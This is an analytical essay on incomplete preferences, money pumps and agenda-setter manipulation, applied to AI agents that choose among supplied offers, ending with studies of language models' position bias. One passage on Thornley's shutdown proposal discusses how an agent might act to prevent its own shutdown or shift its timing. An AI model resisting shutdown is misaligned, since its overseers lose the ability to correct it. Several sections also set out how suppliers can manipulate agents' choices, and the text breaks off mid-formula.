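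A feed of offers may also be endless. *Decisions over Sequences* (Bhardwaj and Chatterjee, 2026) studies agents that face endless sequences drawn from a finite set of options, with repeats allowed, and decide for themselves when to stop. It proves that if an agent eventually stops on every sequence, there is a single number k such that the agent never looks past the k-th offer in any sequence. Without such a limit, for every number n there would be a sequence on which the agent looks past the n-th offer, and one could use these to construct a sequence on which it never stops. A supplier that controls the feed can therefore hide B by filling the first k places with other offers, repeating some if it runs out.

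Das (2026), in *Pairwise Beats All-at-Once*, argues on theoretical grounds that showing options a few at a time helps shoppers with limited attention. In Das's example, a shopper values coffee at 8, juice at 7 and tea at 6. If the shopper sees all three at once, they may overlook the coffee and take juice. If they choose between coffee and tea first, and then between the winner and juice, they end up with coffee. Because this shopper has a complete ranking, the order of the pairs doesn't matter as long as they pay attention to each one, whereas the order does matter with A and B.

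### Losses that preferences permit and losses they force

If a designer drops inertia and lets the agent choose freely whenever it prefers neither option, the agent is exposed to the money pump for incomplete preferences, in which it swaps A for B and then B for A−.

The best-known money pumps exploit preferences that run in a circle. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines a professor who prefers contract C to contract A, B to C, and A to B. The dean charges $20 for each switch, so after three switches the professor is back with contract A and has lost $60. The professor's preferences favour every switch, whereas the agent's preferences in the case of A, B and A− require neither swap. Gustafsson calls a pump "forcing" if rationality requires the agent to go along at every step, and "non-forcing" if rationality permits the agent to go along but also to stop at some step.

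Gustafsson grants that a non-forcing pump is a poor way to make money, because the agent may stop at B, and the supplier will then have only swapped B for A. But a supplier that values A and B equally loses nothing if that happens.

The losses can also be large. The agent may swap A, which scores (9,5), for E, because the first evaluator prefers E. It may then swap E for an option that scores (2,2), because the second evaluator gives E only a 1. Both swaps are permissible, but they leave the agent with an option worse than S.

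A cautious agent could avoid the first pump by planning ahead. If it takes B, it might end with A−, which is worse than A, and it has no chance of ending with anything better than A. So it keeps A. But Gustafsson shows that this kind of caution allows a supplier to force a loss. Suppose the agent holds A and knows that it will get up to four offers, and that accepting one ends the series. The supplier offers A−, then an option that scores (7,3.5), then B, and finally B−, which scores (4,8). The agent reasons backwards from the last offer:

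| Offer | What refusing could lead to | Cautious agent's decision |
|---|---|---|
| 4th: B− (4,8) | A | Either, since A and B− are incomparable |
| 3rd: B (5,9) | A or B− | Accept, since B− is worse than B and A is not better |
| 2nd: (7,3.5) | B | Either, since the two are incomparable |
| 1st: A− (8,4) | (7,3.5) or B | Accept, since (7,3.5) is worse than A− and B is not better |

The agent accepts A− immediately, although it could have kept A by refusing all four offers. A short-sighted agent that compared only A− with A would have refused A−.

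The argument assumes what Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability: what it is rational to do at any point depends only on what the agent can still reach from there. At the fourth offer, for example, it doesn't matter that the agent has just refused B, which it prefers to B−. The main replies in defense of incomplete preferences let the agent's choice depend on its current holding or its past refusals.

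### Keeping the status quo and remembering refusals

Mandler proposes in reply that an agent keep the status quo until an offer is unambiguously better. Such an inertial agent refuses all four of Gustafsson's offers and keeps A.

The agent's choices can still look irrational. It refuses B when it holds A− and refuses A when it holds B, yet it gives up A− for A. An observer who read each choice as a preference would conclude that the agent has cyclic preferences, with A− preferred to B, B to A, and A to A−. *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice* (Mandler, 2005) defends this kind of pattern as rational. The cycle does the agent no harm because the agent never moves to anything worse.

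Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, contrasts this explanation with one common among behavioural economists, in which a person's preferences change with what the person owns. If preferences change, nobody can say whether a trade made the person better or worse off, but if they are incomplete and stay the same, moving from A− to A is still an improvement.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed a more flexible policy, under which an agent never takes an option worse than one it has already turned down. Giving up an option in a swap counts as turning it down. The agent may still swap A for B, but it must then refuse A−, which is worse than A. The table compares the possible results when the agent starts at S.

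| Offers in order | Inertia | Free picking | Free picking with Thornley's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | A | A or B | A or B |
| A−, B | A− | A− or B | A− or B |
| A−, B, A | A | A or B | A or B |
| A, B, A− | A | A, B or A− | A or B |
| E, then (2,2) | S | S, E or (2,2) | S or E |

The policy prevents the agent from ending below something it turned down, but it doesn't keep the agent away from E.

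If the agent's preferences are transitive and it foresees its offers, Thornley's policy never makes it act against a strict preference. Suppose it did. Of the agent's two remaining options, the policy would rule out the better one because the agent had turned down something better still. By transitivity, the other option would also be worse than what the agent turned down. An agent with foresight would not have left itself with only those two options.

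An agent without foresight can easily end up in a situation where the policy rules out every available option. Suppose it swaps A for B, and the supplier then recalls B and offers A− or the option that scores (7,3.5). The policy rules out both because A beats them, and it even rules out returning to S. A designer who uses the policy has to decide in advance what the agent should do in that situation.

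### Dynamic Strong Maximality

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, develops a similar idea into a rule for choosing between whole plans. It builds on a rule for single choices, which Bradley (2015) calls Strong Maximality in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. An agent following Bradley's rule discards every option that it ranks below another, and then any option that it considers exactly as good as a discarded one. The running example has no such ties, so the agent keeps every option that it doesn't rank below another.

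Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, also takes account of the options the agent had earlier. The agent considers the plans that are acceptable among those still open to it, and follows one that no acceptable plan beat at an earlier stage. In the pump from A to B to A−, the agent can plan to end with A, B or A−. At the start, it rejects the plan to end with A− because A beats A−. Once it holds B, its preferences alone would let it swap B for A−, but the rule forbids the swap because the agent could earlier have kept A. The rule only settles choices that the agent's preferences leave open, so it never makes the agent take an option it ranks below another that is still available.

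Theorists disagree about how an agent should plan, so Petersen tests the rule with three kinds of planner:

| Planner | How it chooses | Result under Dynamic Strong Maximality |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Starts on the best plan it can see and reconsiders at every step | Never follows a plan that another available plan beats, provided the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards |
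| Sophisticated | Predicts its own later choices and works backwards | The same, without that condition |
| Resolute | Picks a plan at the start and keeps to it | The same, because it only adopts plans that no other plan beats |

The sophisticated planner was the hardest case because an agent that can't rank its later options can't predict which one it will take. Petersen's agent therefore solves the problem once for each option it might take, then picks the best of these solutions. This method can still lead to a loss if the agent uses only Bradley's rule, but not if it also has the added memory.

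### Gustafsson's case against relying on plans

Gustafsson argues that no form of resolute choice protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps. If the agent sticks to a plan that it now prefers to abandon, it acts against everything it currently cares about. If it changes its preferences to fit the plan, it no longer has its original preferences. If adopting the plan removes the later options, the agent faces a different problem from the one in the pump, and the supplier could charge for this way of avoiding the pump. And if the agent simply cares about keeping to its plans, it gives weight to a sunk cost.

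Thornley's policy and Petersen's rule mostly escape these objections, because they don't require the agent to act against its current preferences. They are closest to what Gustafsson calls the Conservative Approach, on which the agent follows its plan unless it prefers not to. Gustafsson accepts that this approach would block the four-offer pump if rationality required it, but sees no reason why rationality would require it. Suppose the agent planned to keep A and has reached the fourth offer, B−. It has never preferred A to B−, and it had ruled out B− only because B was available. Since B is no longer available, it is hard to say what would be irrational about taking B− now.

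This is a good objection to the claim that every rational agent must keep to its plans, but a much weaker objection to building an agent that does. Refusing B− leaves the agent with A, which it doesn't consider any worse. Gustafsson says the parallel argument against circular preferences isn't meant to show that avoiding them is useful. A designer mainly wants to know whether the agent can follow the rule and whether the rule prevents losses. Petersen's theorems answer both questions, at least for an agent that knows what choices are coming.

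### Using refused offers against the agent

A supplier can also exploit a rule that bars the agent from taking anything a refused offer beats. Suppose the agent holds B and follows Thornley's policy, and B's supplier can predict how the agent breaks ties. The supplier offers an option that scores (30,8), which does not beat B because the second evaluator gives B a 9. If the agent refuses the offer, it can never later take any of B's rivals (A, A− and E), because (30,8) beats all of them.

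If the supplier is sure the agent will refuse, the offer need not be genuine. The agent could protect itself by counting only refusals of offers it has verified, but then a supplier might try to run the pump with offers the agent cannot verify. This trick causes an inertial agent no further loss, because once it holds B it refuses A, A− and E anyway.

The supplier can also conceal future offers. Suppose the agent can take A− now or wait for B, and doesn't know that waiting would also bring an offer of A. It may take A− and regret it. Petersen points out that such mistakes come from ignorance, not incompleteness, since an agent that considered A− and B equally good could make the same mistake. That is a fair defence of incomplete preferences, but concealment is still just as useful to the supplier.

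### Does repeated choice complete the preferences?

If every refusal limits later choices, an agent might eventually behave as though it could rank everything. Petersen calls this the trammelling concern, and it came up in a debate about AI systems that accept being shut down. Thornley proposes giving a system preferences that leave outcomes unranked when they differ in the time of shutdown, so that it has no reason to give anything up to hasten or prevent its shutdown. The proposal could fail if repeated choice led the system to act as though it ranked those outcomes.

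Petersen was answering *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023), which describes someone who prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. Pepperoni, mushroom and anchovy correspond to A, A− and B. Wentworth and Lorell argued that agents with such preferences end up playing dominated strategies.

Petersen answers that when an agent knows all its future choices, picking a plan does not amount to forming a preference. Petersen imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking, anyone can predict which one it will reach, but it could just as well have set off towards the other.

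Unforeseen choices are more difficult. Petersen proves that if the agent discovers new choices but no new options, it keeps its freedom to pick among the initially acceptable options. New options can reduce that freedom. Suppose the agent believes it is choosing between A and B, takes B, and then learns that it can swap B for A−. An extended version of the rule forbids taking anything worse than what the agent knew it could have had, so the agent must now keep B. If it had faced only the choice between B and A−, it could have taken either.

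Petersen puts a limit on how far this can go. Suppose the options fall into classes, and the agent can compare two options exactly when they belong to the same class. Then the agent can always pick freely among at least as many options as there are classes. Roughly, these are the best options in each class. Without S, the running example has three classes: A with A−, B alone, and E alone. So A, B and E all remain open.

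With S included, the options no longer form such classes, because the agent can compare S with both A and B but cannot compare A with B. Any option that is clearly worse than two incomparable ones causes this problem, so the bound often won't apply to an agent that follows unanimity. Another of Petersen's results does apply, because it requires only transitive preferences. The agent can always pick freely among options that are incomparable with one another, as long as it has encountered no option that beats any of them. A, B and E meet this condition until the agent encounters an option that beats one of them.

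In the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objected that the agent's actual behavior is what matters for shutdown, not which plans it could permissibly have chosen. On this reading, the agent picks a plan at the start and then acts as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. The rule therefore "frontloads all the trammelling". An agent that happened to pick a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button might then try to prevent anyone from pressing it.

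Petersen agreed that permissibility is not enough to make an agent accept shutdown, and said that other parts of Thornley's proposal must ensure that it does. But Petersen denied that the agent is acting on complete preferences. An observer who sees it choose B from A, A− and B, and concludes that it considers A and B equally good, will expect it always to choose B+ (6,10) over A, but the agent may still choose A.

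In another participant's example, the agent must choose between A− and B, knowing that it can later swap B for A. Petersen's rule permits it to end with A or B but not A−, so it has to take B first. Petersen stresses that the agent may still end with either A or B, while the critic stresses that it now reliably chooses B over A−, although it cannot rank them, because B can be swapped for something better than A−. If A− and B were outcomes with different shutdown times, the agent would have a reason to influence when it shuts down.

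Both descriptions of the example are correct. Petersen shows that the agent's underlying preferences keep their gaps, and the critics show that an agent that plans ahead will move from one side of a gap to the other when it gains by doing so. It was left open whether an agent that followed both Petersen's rule and the rest of Thornley's proposal would still do this, because Petersen had not yet worked out how the two combine.

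The critics' point is more useful to a supplier, because it suggests a way to move the agent to E. Suppose the agent holds A−, and the supplier promises that if it takes E, it can then swap E for A. An agent that plans ahead and trusts the promise takes E. If the supplier breaks the promise, the agent is left with E, which the second evaluator scores below even S. Suppose instead that the agent thinks the supplier will keep the promise with probability p, and that the agent's evaluators compare expected scores. The second evaluator then favours the deal only if 5p + 1(1 − p) > 4, or p > 3/4. An inertial agent refuses E however reliable the supplier is, so it avoids being stuck with E but also misses the chance to get A from a supplier that would keep the promise.

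### Splitting a good deal into bad ones

A money pump splits a loss into steps. A supplier can also split a gain, as with the trades of apples for oranges, so that the agent refuses every part of a deal it would accept as a whole.

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, uses a pair of bets to argue that perfectly rational agents always have precise probabilities. Suppose that an agent's estimates of the probability of some event run from 0.1 to 0.8, and that it will get an offer of each of these bets, one straight after the other:

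| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen | Expected value at 0.1 | Expected value at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bet | −$10 | +$15 | +$12.50 | −$5 |
| Second bet | +$15 | −$10 | −$7.50 | +$10 |
| Both bets | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 |

Each bet looks bad on some of the agent's estimates, so an inertial agent that considers them separately refuses both. Together they would have paid it $5 whatever happened. An agent with one precise probability that valued bets by their expected payoff would accept at least one of them, because the first is worth taking at any probability below 0.6 and the second at any probability above 0.4.

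Elga's agent knows from the start that both bets are coming, so it could have planned to take both and secured a sure gain. An agent that didn't know about the second bet could reasonably defend refusing both by saying that nobody ever offered it a sure gain, since the first bet was gone by the time the second arrived. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, replies that Elga has not made the case for the principle of sequential choice behind the argument.

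An agent can also avoid the mistake without adopting a precise probability, by applying its rule to plans instead of single offers. Taking both bets is the only plan that beats doing nothing on every estimate, so an agent that applies inertia to plans takes both. Petersen's rule allows the agent to take either bet or both, and excludes only refusing both, because taking both beats that. An agent that refuses the first bet must therefore take the second, even though it could have refused the second if it had been the only bet offered. Gustafsson's objection applies here too, because the first bet is gone by then and the agent is choosing only between the second bet and nothing.

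None of this helps an agent that doesn't know which offers will come later. A supplier that wants the agent to stay at its default can split a good deal into two offers and mention the second only after the first has lapsed.

A supplier that wants a sale can do the opposite. The agent refuses E because the second evaluator scores it two points below S. If the supplier adds an extra that raises this score by three points without changing the other, the package scores (12,4) and beats S. An inertial agent accepts it and will then refuse both A and B.

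## What an agenda setter gains under majority, supermajority and unanimity rules

A designer may want to relax the unanimity rule so that an agent turns down fewer good offers. An agent with three evaluators could accept an option that any two of them prefer to its current one, and an agent with five could require four to agree. But such an agent works like a small legislature, in which the evaluators vote and the supplier decides what they vote on.

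Suppose a third evaluator joins the running example and the menu is S, A and E:

| | S | A | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| First evaluator | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Second evaluator | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Third evaluator | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Under majority rule the agent can rank every pair, but its preferences form a cycle, because it prefers A to S, E to A, and S to E. If an agenda setter that wants the agent to take E offers it first, the agent refuses and keeps the default, S. If the agenda setter offers A first and then E, the agent switches to A and then to E, which two of its three evaluators score below S.

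### Majority cycles

Such circles are common when options vary along several dimensions. The classic result comes from Richard McKelvey's *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976), which considers voters who compare two policies at a time and always back the one they like better, without asking what will come up next. In rich policy settings, a setter can get any policy it wants from such voters by putting proposals in the right order.

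*General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey 1979) extends the result to a much wider class of preferences, requiring only that each voter's preferences are continuous and that no two voters' preferences coincide locally. Almost any two policies then have a chain between them in which each policy defeats the one before it. McKelvey adds that the chain can even lead to policies that every voter likes less than some particular alternative.

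*Agenda Influence and Its Implications* (1977) describes how Michael Levine and Charles Plott tried to influence a real group's decision through its agenda. Their flying club had to choose a new fleet of aircraft, and they designed the meeting's agenda so that the votes would lead to the fleet they wanted. The club chose that fleet. One meeting can't show whether another agenda would have led to a different choice, but the agenda did affect groups' choices in their laboratory experiments.

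Some outcomes are harder to reach than others, even when a chain leads to each of them. Feld, Grofman and Miller, in *Limits on Agenda Control*, show that an agenda can move the outcome towards the centre of the voters' positions much more easily than away from it, and they expect plausible agendas to end near the centre.

### Voters who look ahead

McKelvey's voters are short-sighted. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast's *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions* (1981), published as an article in 1984, studies more careful voters, who consider where each proposal will eventually lead.

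*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of the difference foresight makes. Three voters choose among four policies, and the default is z, the setter's least favourite.

| | Ranking from best to worst |
|---|---|
| Setter | w, x, y, z |
| Voter 1 | z, w, x, y |
| Voter 2 | x, y, z, w |
| Voter 3 | y, z, w, x |

A majority prefers y to z, x to y, and w to x. If the voters are short-sighted, the setter can propose y, then x, then w, and each proposal passes. The setter gets w, its favourite policy, although all three voters would rather have kept z.

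Foresighted voters facing the same fixed list would stop at y, because they know that accepting x would lead to w in the last vote, and a majority prefers y to w. The setter can do better by listing x first and y second. Although a majority prefers z to x, the voters know that if they reject x, y will defeat z in the second vote. A majority prefers x to y, so x passes the first vote and then defeats y in the second.

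The setter cannot get w with any fixed agenda, because z "covers" w. One policy covers another if it defeats the other in a majority vote and every policy that defeats it also defeats the other. Here z defeats w, and so does y, the only policy that defeats z. Shepsle and Weingast showed that a setter with a fixed agenda can get only policies that the default does not cover.

### Proposals in real time

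A supplier usually doesn't have to commit to a list of offers in advance and can wait for a reply before choosing the next one. Ali and colleagues model this with a setter who proposes one policy in each of a fixed number of rounds. Voters choose between the proposal and the current default, and the winner becomes the new default. The default after the last round takes effect. Everyone anticipates what will happen in later rounds, and each voter votes as if their own vote will decide the result.

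It isn't obvious whether the setter gains by choosing each proposal as it goes instead of fixing them all in advance. It can adapt each proposal to what has happened, but it can't commit to a later proposal that it won't want to make when the time comes.

The solution uses what Ali and colleagues call the favourite-improvement map. Let M(p) contain the policy p and every policy that a majority strictly prefers to p, and let u_A be the setter's own utility. Then

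φ(p) = argmax of u_A(r) over all r in M(p).

φ(p) is the best result the setter can get from a single vote when the default is p. In the example, φ(z) = y, φ(y) = x, φ(x) = w and φ(w) = w.

When there are finitely many policies and nobody is indifferent between any two, the result of T rounds starting from p is φ applied T times, written φ^T(p). From z, one round gives the setter y, two give it x, and three give it w. The setter can get there by proposing y, x and w in turn, as it would with short-sighted voters, but these voters accept for a different reason:

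| Round | Default | Proposal | Final result if it passes | Final result if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z | y | w | x |
| 2 | y | x | w | x |
| 3 | x | w | w | x |

In every round the real choice is between w and x, and voters 1 and 3 prefer w. Both would rather keep z, but if they rejected the first proposal, voters 1 and 2 would back a later one that leads to x, because they both prefer x to y. Voter 3 considers x the worst policy and so settles for w.

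The general proof follows the same steps. Suppose the formula holds for T − 1 rounds. If the voters reject the first of T proposals, the result will be φ^(T−1)(p), so a majority will accept only a proposal that leads to something it likes better. The setter's favourite among those results is φ^T(p), by the definition of φ, and the setter can reach it by proposing φ(p) in the first round.

### When the setter gets everything

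Each application of φ either improves the result for the setter or leaves it unchanged. The result can stop improving only at a policy that the setter and a majority cannot jointly improve on. Ali and colleagues call a problem "manipulable" if the setter's favourite is the only such policy. When there are at least n − 1 rounds for n policies, the setter gets its favourite from every default if and only if the problem is manipulable.

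A single sticking point can stop the setter. In a variant of the example, a majority prefers x to both z and w. Starting from z, the setter always ends with x, however many rounds there are. With a fixed list that put w first and y second, the setter would have obtained w, because the voters would have accepted w to avoid y. When the setter chooses proposals in real time, the voters know that it would propose x instead of y, so they can safely refuse w.

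A problem with a small catalogue may well not be manipulable, so a supplier would have to check. In the standard spatial model, where a policy is a point and voters prefer points closer to their own ideal, manipulability depends on the number of dimensions. With three or more, the problem is manipulable for almost every arrangement of ideal points, even if the voters largely agree with one another and the setter wants something far from all of their ideals. So a setter facing a decision with only one or two dimensions can gain by adding another issue, even one on which it already has what it wants.

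The result also depends on a deadline. If the setter can always make another proposal, voters in the four-policy example know that accepting x will lead to w. Starting from z, they accept y and then reject both x and w, because a majority prefers y to w. The setter does worse with unlimited rounds than with three because it can no longer credibly promise to stop at x. A supplier may gain by announcing that an offer closes tonight, if the agent believes it.

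Private information also weakens the result. In *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters* (2024), the ability to revise a rejected proposal can help or harm the setter. Suppose the setter wants as high a policy as possible, and the voter whose support it needs would accept at most 10 in one state and at most 4 in the other. The setter thinks the first state is 80% likely. If it can make only one proposal, its best choice is 10, which gives an expected payoff of 8. If it can revise, its expected payoff under the model's formulas is 8.8 when it can get the highest policy the voter would accept in each state, but only 4 when it cannot get more than 4 in either.

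Rival setters don't necessarily limit this power, either. *Democratic Policy Making with Real-Time Agenda Setting* (Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo, 2002) models majority rule with several people taking turns to propose. When the main conflict is over who gets what, the last proposer is effectively a dictator once enough people have had a turn. The result can leave everyone else worse off than if the group had done nothing.

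### Why extra rounds add nothing under unanimity

Ali and colleagues extend the formula to any voting rule by changing the set of policies that can pass. They focus on rules that give no voter a veto. The result for unanimity requires a separate derivation, which uses only their formula and the transitivity of the unanimity relation.

Under unanimity, M(x) contains x and every option that beats x. Suppose some option y beats φ(x). By definition, φ(x) is either x itself or an option that beats x. In both cases y also beats x, by transitivity. So y was already in M(x), and the setter preferred φ(x) to it. No option that beats φ(x) can therefore tempt the setter to move, which means that

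φ(φ(x)) = φ(x).

The result after T rounds is then the same as after one. The setter gets its favourite among the default and the options that beat it, and no evaluator ends with a score below the default's. The same lower bound applies to a single inertial agent, and the derivation shows that it also holds when the evaluators vote strategically and the setter adapts every proposal.

In the original running example, with two evaluators, the setter therefore cannot move the agent from S to E, however many rounds it has. Unanimity stops the setter from making any evaluator worse off than the default, but it doesn't make the setter share the benefits. If the setter can design its own options, it can offer one that scores (3.1, 3.1) and keep nearly all the gain from the deal.

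The third evaluator changes the result only if the rule also changes. If all three evaluators must agree, the agent keeps S, because the third evaluator gives A a 1 and E a 2. If two of the three votes are enough, φ(S) = A and φ(A) = E, so the setter reaches E in two rounds even if the evaluators look ahead.

### Taking from one evaluator at a time

Requiring four votes out of five can be much less safe than requiring all five when a supplier can move benefits from one evaluator to another.

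Suppose an agent divides a budget of 100 points among five users, each with an evaluator that scores options by the points that user gets. Each user starts with 20 points. A proposal needs four votes to pass, and the evaluators are short-sighted, accepting any proposal that gives their own user more than the current default. In each round, the setter takes one user's whole share, gives the other four users one point each and keeps the rest.

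| After round | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | User 4 | User 5 | Setter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 16 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 22 | 22 | 22 | 33 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 23 | 23 | 51 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 24 | 70 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 90 |

Each of the five proposals gets four votes, and each user votes for four of them. Yet all five users finish far below the 20 points they started with. If the setter could give only a tenth of a point for each vote, it would finish with 99 points. Under unanimity, the first proposal would have failed because user 1 loses 20 points. The setter could never gain anything under that rule in this case, since every point it keeps has to come from a user.

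Foresight doesn't save the evaluators. Ali and colleagues prove this for what they call distribution problems, which have two features:

- Scarcity: if someone has less than the most they could get, then either someone else has more than their minimum, or another policy would make everyone better off.
- Transferability: if someone has more than their minimum, another policy would make everyone else better off.

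Any such problem is manipulable under every rule that gives no voter a veto, because the setter can always improve its own position and that of all the voters but one. If a proposal needs q votes out of n, and q is less than n, the setter gets its favourite policy within

⌈n/(n − q)⌉ rounds,

where the brackets mean rounding up. Roughly, the setter can do without n − q votes each time, so it can strip that many voters in one round and needs enough rounds to reach them all. With five evaluators, three rounds are enough when a proposal needs three votes, and five when it needs four. With 100 evaluators and a quota of 90, ten rounds are enough. When q equals n, the formula divides by zero.

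A smaller case shows why looking ahead doesn't protect voters. Three voters hold 50, 30 and 20 points, and two votes pass a proposal. The setter takes the first voter's points if there is one round, the first two voters' points if there are two, and everyone's points if there are three. With three rounds, the first two voters know that if they reject the first proposal, the setter will take all their points in the remaining two rounds, so they lose nothing by accepting it.

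Those two voters are indifferent, and the theorem depends on how voters treat such ties. It assumes that each voter always resolves the same tie in the same way, that the result depends only on the current default and the number of rounds left, and that nobody is indifferent over a whole region of policies. Ali and colleagues describe an equilibrium that breaks the first assumption because voters accept ties in the last two rounds but refuse them earlier. The third voter then keeps the 20 points however many rounds there are.

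The result matters most for agents that divide money, computing time or some other resource, because a supplier can then compensate four evaluators by taking from the fifth. A shopping agent that chooses from a short list of finished products is less vulnerable, because the supplier may have no product that is worse on just one criterion. Still, an optional payment or discount can turn an ordinary choice into a distribution problem. The possibility of transfers gives the setter its power, even if it ends up paying no one.

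### Choosing only the order

So far the setter has also decided what to leave out. Barberà and Gerber (2017), in *Sequential voting and agenda manipulation*, ask what it can achieve if every option has to appear and it can choose only the order. It must fix the order in advance, and the voters look ahead. They compare two procedures:

- Under the amendment procedure, the voters choose between the first two options, then between the winner and the third, and so on.
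- Under the successive procedure, they vote on whether to accept the first option. If they do, voting ends. If not, they vote on the second, and so on.

In their main version, the option later in the order prevails unless enough voters prefer the result of choosing the earlier one.

The order makes no difference under either procedure if one option defeats all the others and none defeats it. Otherwise, the setter has some influence. It can achieve everything under the successive procedure that it can under the amendment procedure, and sometimes more. The amendment procedure never selects an option that every voter ranks below another on the list, but the successive procedure can do so with any quota short of unanimity.

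No single quota always restricts an agenda setter most. Simple majority makes the order of the agenda irrelevant for the widest range of preferences, but where the order does matter, a higher or lower quota may restrict the setter more. In one of Barberà and Gerber's examples, two of five voters rank z > y > x, two rank y > x > z, and one ranks x > z > y. Under the amendment procedure, a setter can get any of the three alternatives chosen when the quota is one, three or five votes, but only y or z when it is two or four.

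Surprisingly, unanimity gives the setter a wider choice of outcomes under the amendment procedure than any other quota does. The setter can get any option that no other option beats by putting the options in a suitable order. In the running example with two evaluators, the setter can get E by listing it last, because the option that survives the earlier votes would have to beat E to win, and no option beats E.

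This result differs from the earlier derivation because the setter now controls the default. In the earlier case the default was fixed at S, so E had to beat S and failed. Here the setter chooses the order and can make E the default, so the other options have to beat E. An agent that requires unanimity among its evaluators therefore loses most of the protection this rule provides if it lets a supplier decide what happens when they disagree.

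The convention for ties also matters. Barberà and Gerber also consider a version of the successive procedure in which voters accept an earlier option unless enough of them prefer the result of continuing. Suppose two evaluators use this version with a unanimity rule and vote on A−, B and A in that order. If they rejected A−, they would accept B, because A does not beat B. Since B does not beat A− either, they accept A− at the first vote, although A is on the list and beats it. An inertial agent that went through the whole list would swap A− for A.

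These differences between procedures largely disappear when the setter proposes in real time. Ali and colleagues show that the final result is the same whether an accepted proposal ends the process or becomes the new default, unless the setter can propose some policies only in the first way and others only in the second.

### What unanimity blocks

Under unanimity, the veto that protects each evaluator also lets it block good offers. If five evaluators each recognise a good offer 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all five will approve it about 59% of the time, and at least four will approve it about 92% of the time. If one faulty evaluator scores every alternative below the default, an agent that requires unanimity will never leave the default.

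The European Commission made a similar complaint about unanimity in 2019, when it said the rule had blocked important proposals on growth, competitiveness and tax for years. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023) quotes this statement and shows, with a model, how this can happen even when everyone would gain from an immediate agreement.

In each round, every player announces a minimum share and tries to commit to rejecting anything less. Each commitment holds with probability ρ. A randomly chosen player then proposes how to divide a pie. The proposer is not bound by their own commitment. If the proposal fails, the players try again, but they discount later agreements by a factor δ per round.

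Under unanimity, there is always an equilibrium with wasteful delay. With three players, each demands so much that they can agree only if at least one of the two players responding to the proposal fails to stay committed. The chance of agreement in a round is 1 − ρ², and each player's expected share is

(1 − ρ²) / (3(1 − δρ²)).

If ρ is 0.8 and δ is 0.9, each player demands about 49% of the pie, the players agree in a given round with probability 36%, and delay destroys about 15% of the pie's value on average. With five players and the same ρ, the chance of agreement in the most aggressive equilibrium is below 3% per round. An efficient equilibrium can also exist, and with three players it does whenever ρ is at least one half, so delay is possible but not certain in this example.

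Every equilibrium in the model is efficient under any rule that requires less than unanimity. A player who demands too much can be left out of the deal, so players compete to be included and stop making aggressive commitments.

This bargaining loss applies to an agent only if its evaluators can hold out for more, as programs representing different users might. An evaluator that only reports a fixed score can't hold out, but it can still block a good offer by mistake.

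Miettinen and Vanberg relate their result to a trade-off that James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock described in the 1960s. A larger required majority makes a decision less likely to harm any given person, but makes agreement take more time and effort. In these models, both effects change abruptly when the rule is relaxed from unanimity to one vote fewer. The bargaining delay disappears, but in a distribution problem an agenda setter with enough rounds gets everything.

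## Language-model agents choosing from supplied menus

Language models tend to pick a clearly better option wherever it appears on the menu, but when no option is clearly better, the order of the list can determine their choice. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between two investment portfolios, giving the expected return and the standard deviation (a measure of risk) of each. The models had to answer immediately with a single letter. Seven models saw the same pairs in both orders, so if a model took the first-listed portfolio both times, or the second both times, it was choosing by position.

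| Pair of portfolios | Choices decided by position | Range across the seven models |
|---|---|---|
| One has a higher return and a lower risk | 0 of 1,260 | 0% |
| The higher return comes with a higher risk | 14% | 4% to 20% |
| A formula fitted to the model's choices scores them equally | 42% | 27% to 59% |

An agent that followed the unanimity rule and broke ties by position would produce a pattern like this. So would a model that ranks every pair but gives a small bonus to one slot. Let d be the strength of its preference for portfolio X over Y, and b the bonus for the first slot. The first slot leads by b + d when X comes first and by b − d when Y does. The model therefore picks the same slot in both orders only if b is larger than d in absolute value, so position decides the choice only when the preference between the two portfolios is weak.

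Buchanan and Foster measured d in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between two options' probabilities. Its average size was 6.1 for the first kind of pair, 4.2 for the second and 1.8 for the third. A value of 1.8 means odds of about six to one, so the model is not evenly split on many of the pairs that the formula scores equally.

They also added a third portfolio that was worse than both others, much like adding S to a menu of A and B. This often changed the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. On an index where 1 means no change, the twelve models' averages ranged from 0.12 to 0.92. For a single comparison, 0.12 would mean the odds had changed about fifteenfold. Such a change alters the choice only if the two portfolios were already close.

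None of the twelve was a reasoning model, but reasoning may not help. When four of the smaller models generated an explanation before answering, the position bonus grew in each, rising from 0.17 to 2.63 in Llama 3.1 8B.

### How added options shift a model's odds

In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) studied menu dependence in Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for every option on a list. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis code before measuring anything. Jev had to label texts, such as messages from bank customers, so every menu had a right answer.

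For each text, call the right label R and its strongest wrong rival W. The measure is

L = ln[(P(R) + 0.005) / (P(W) + 0.005)],

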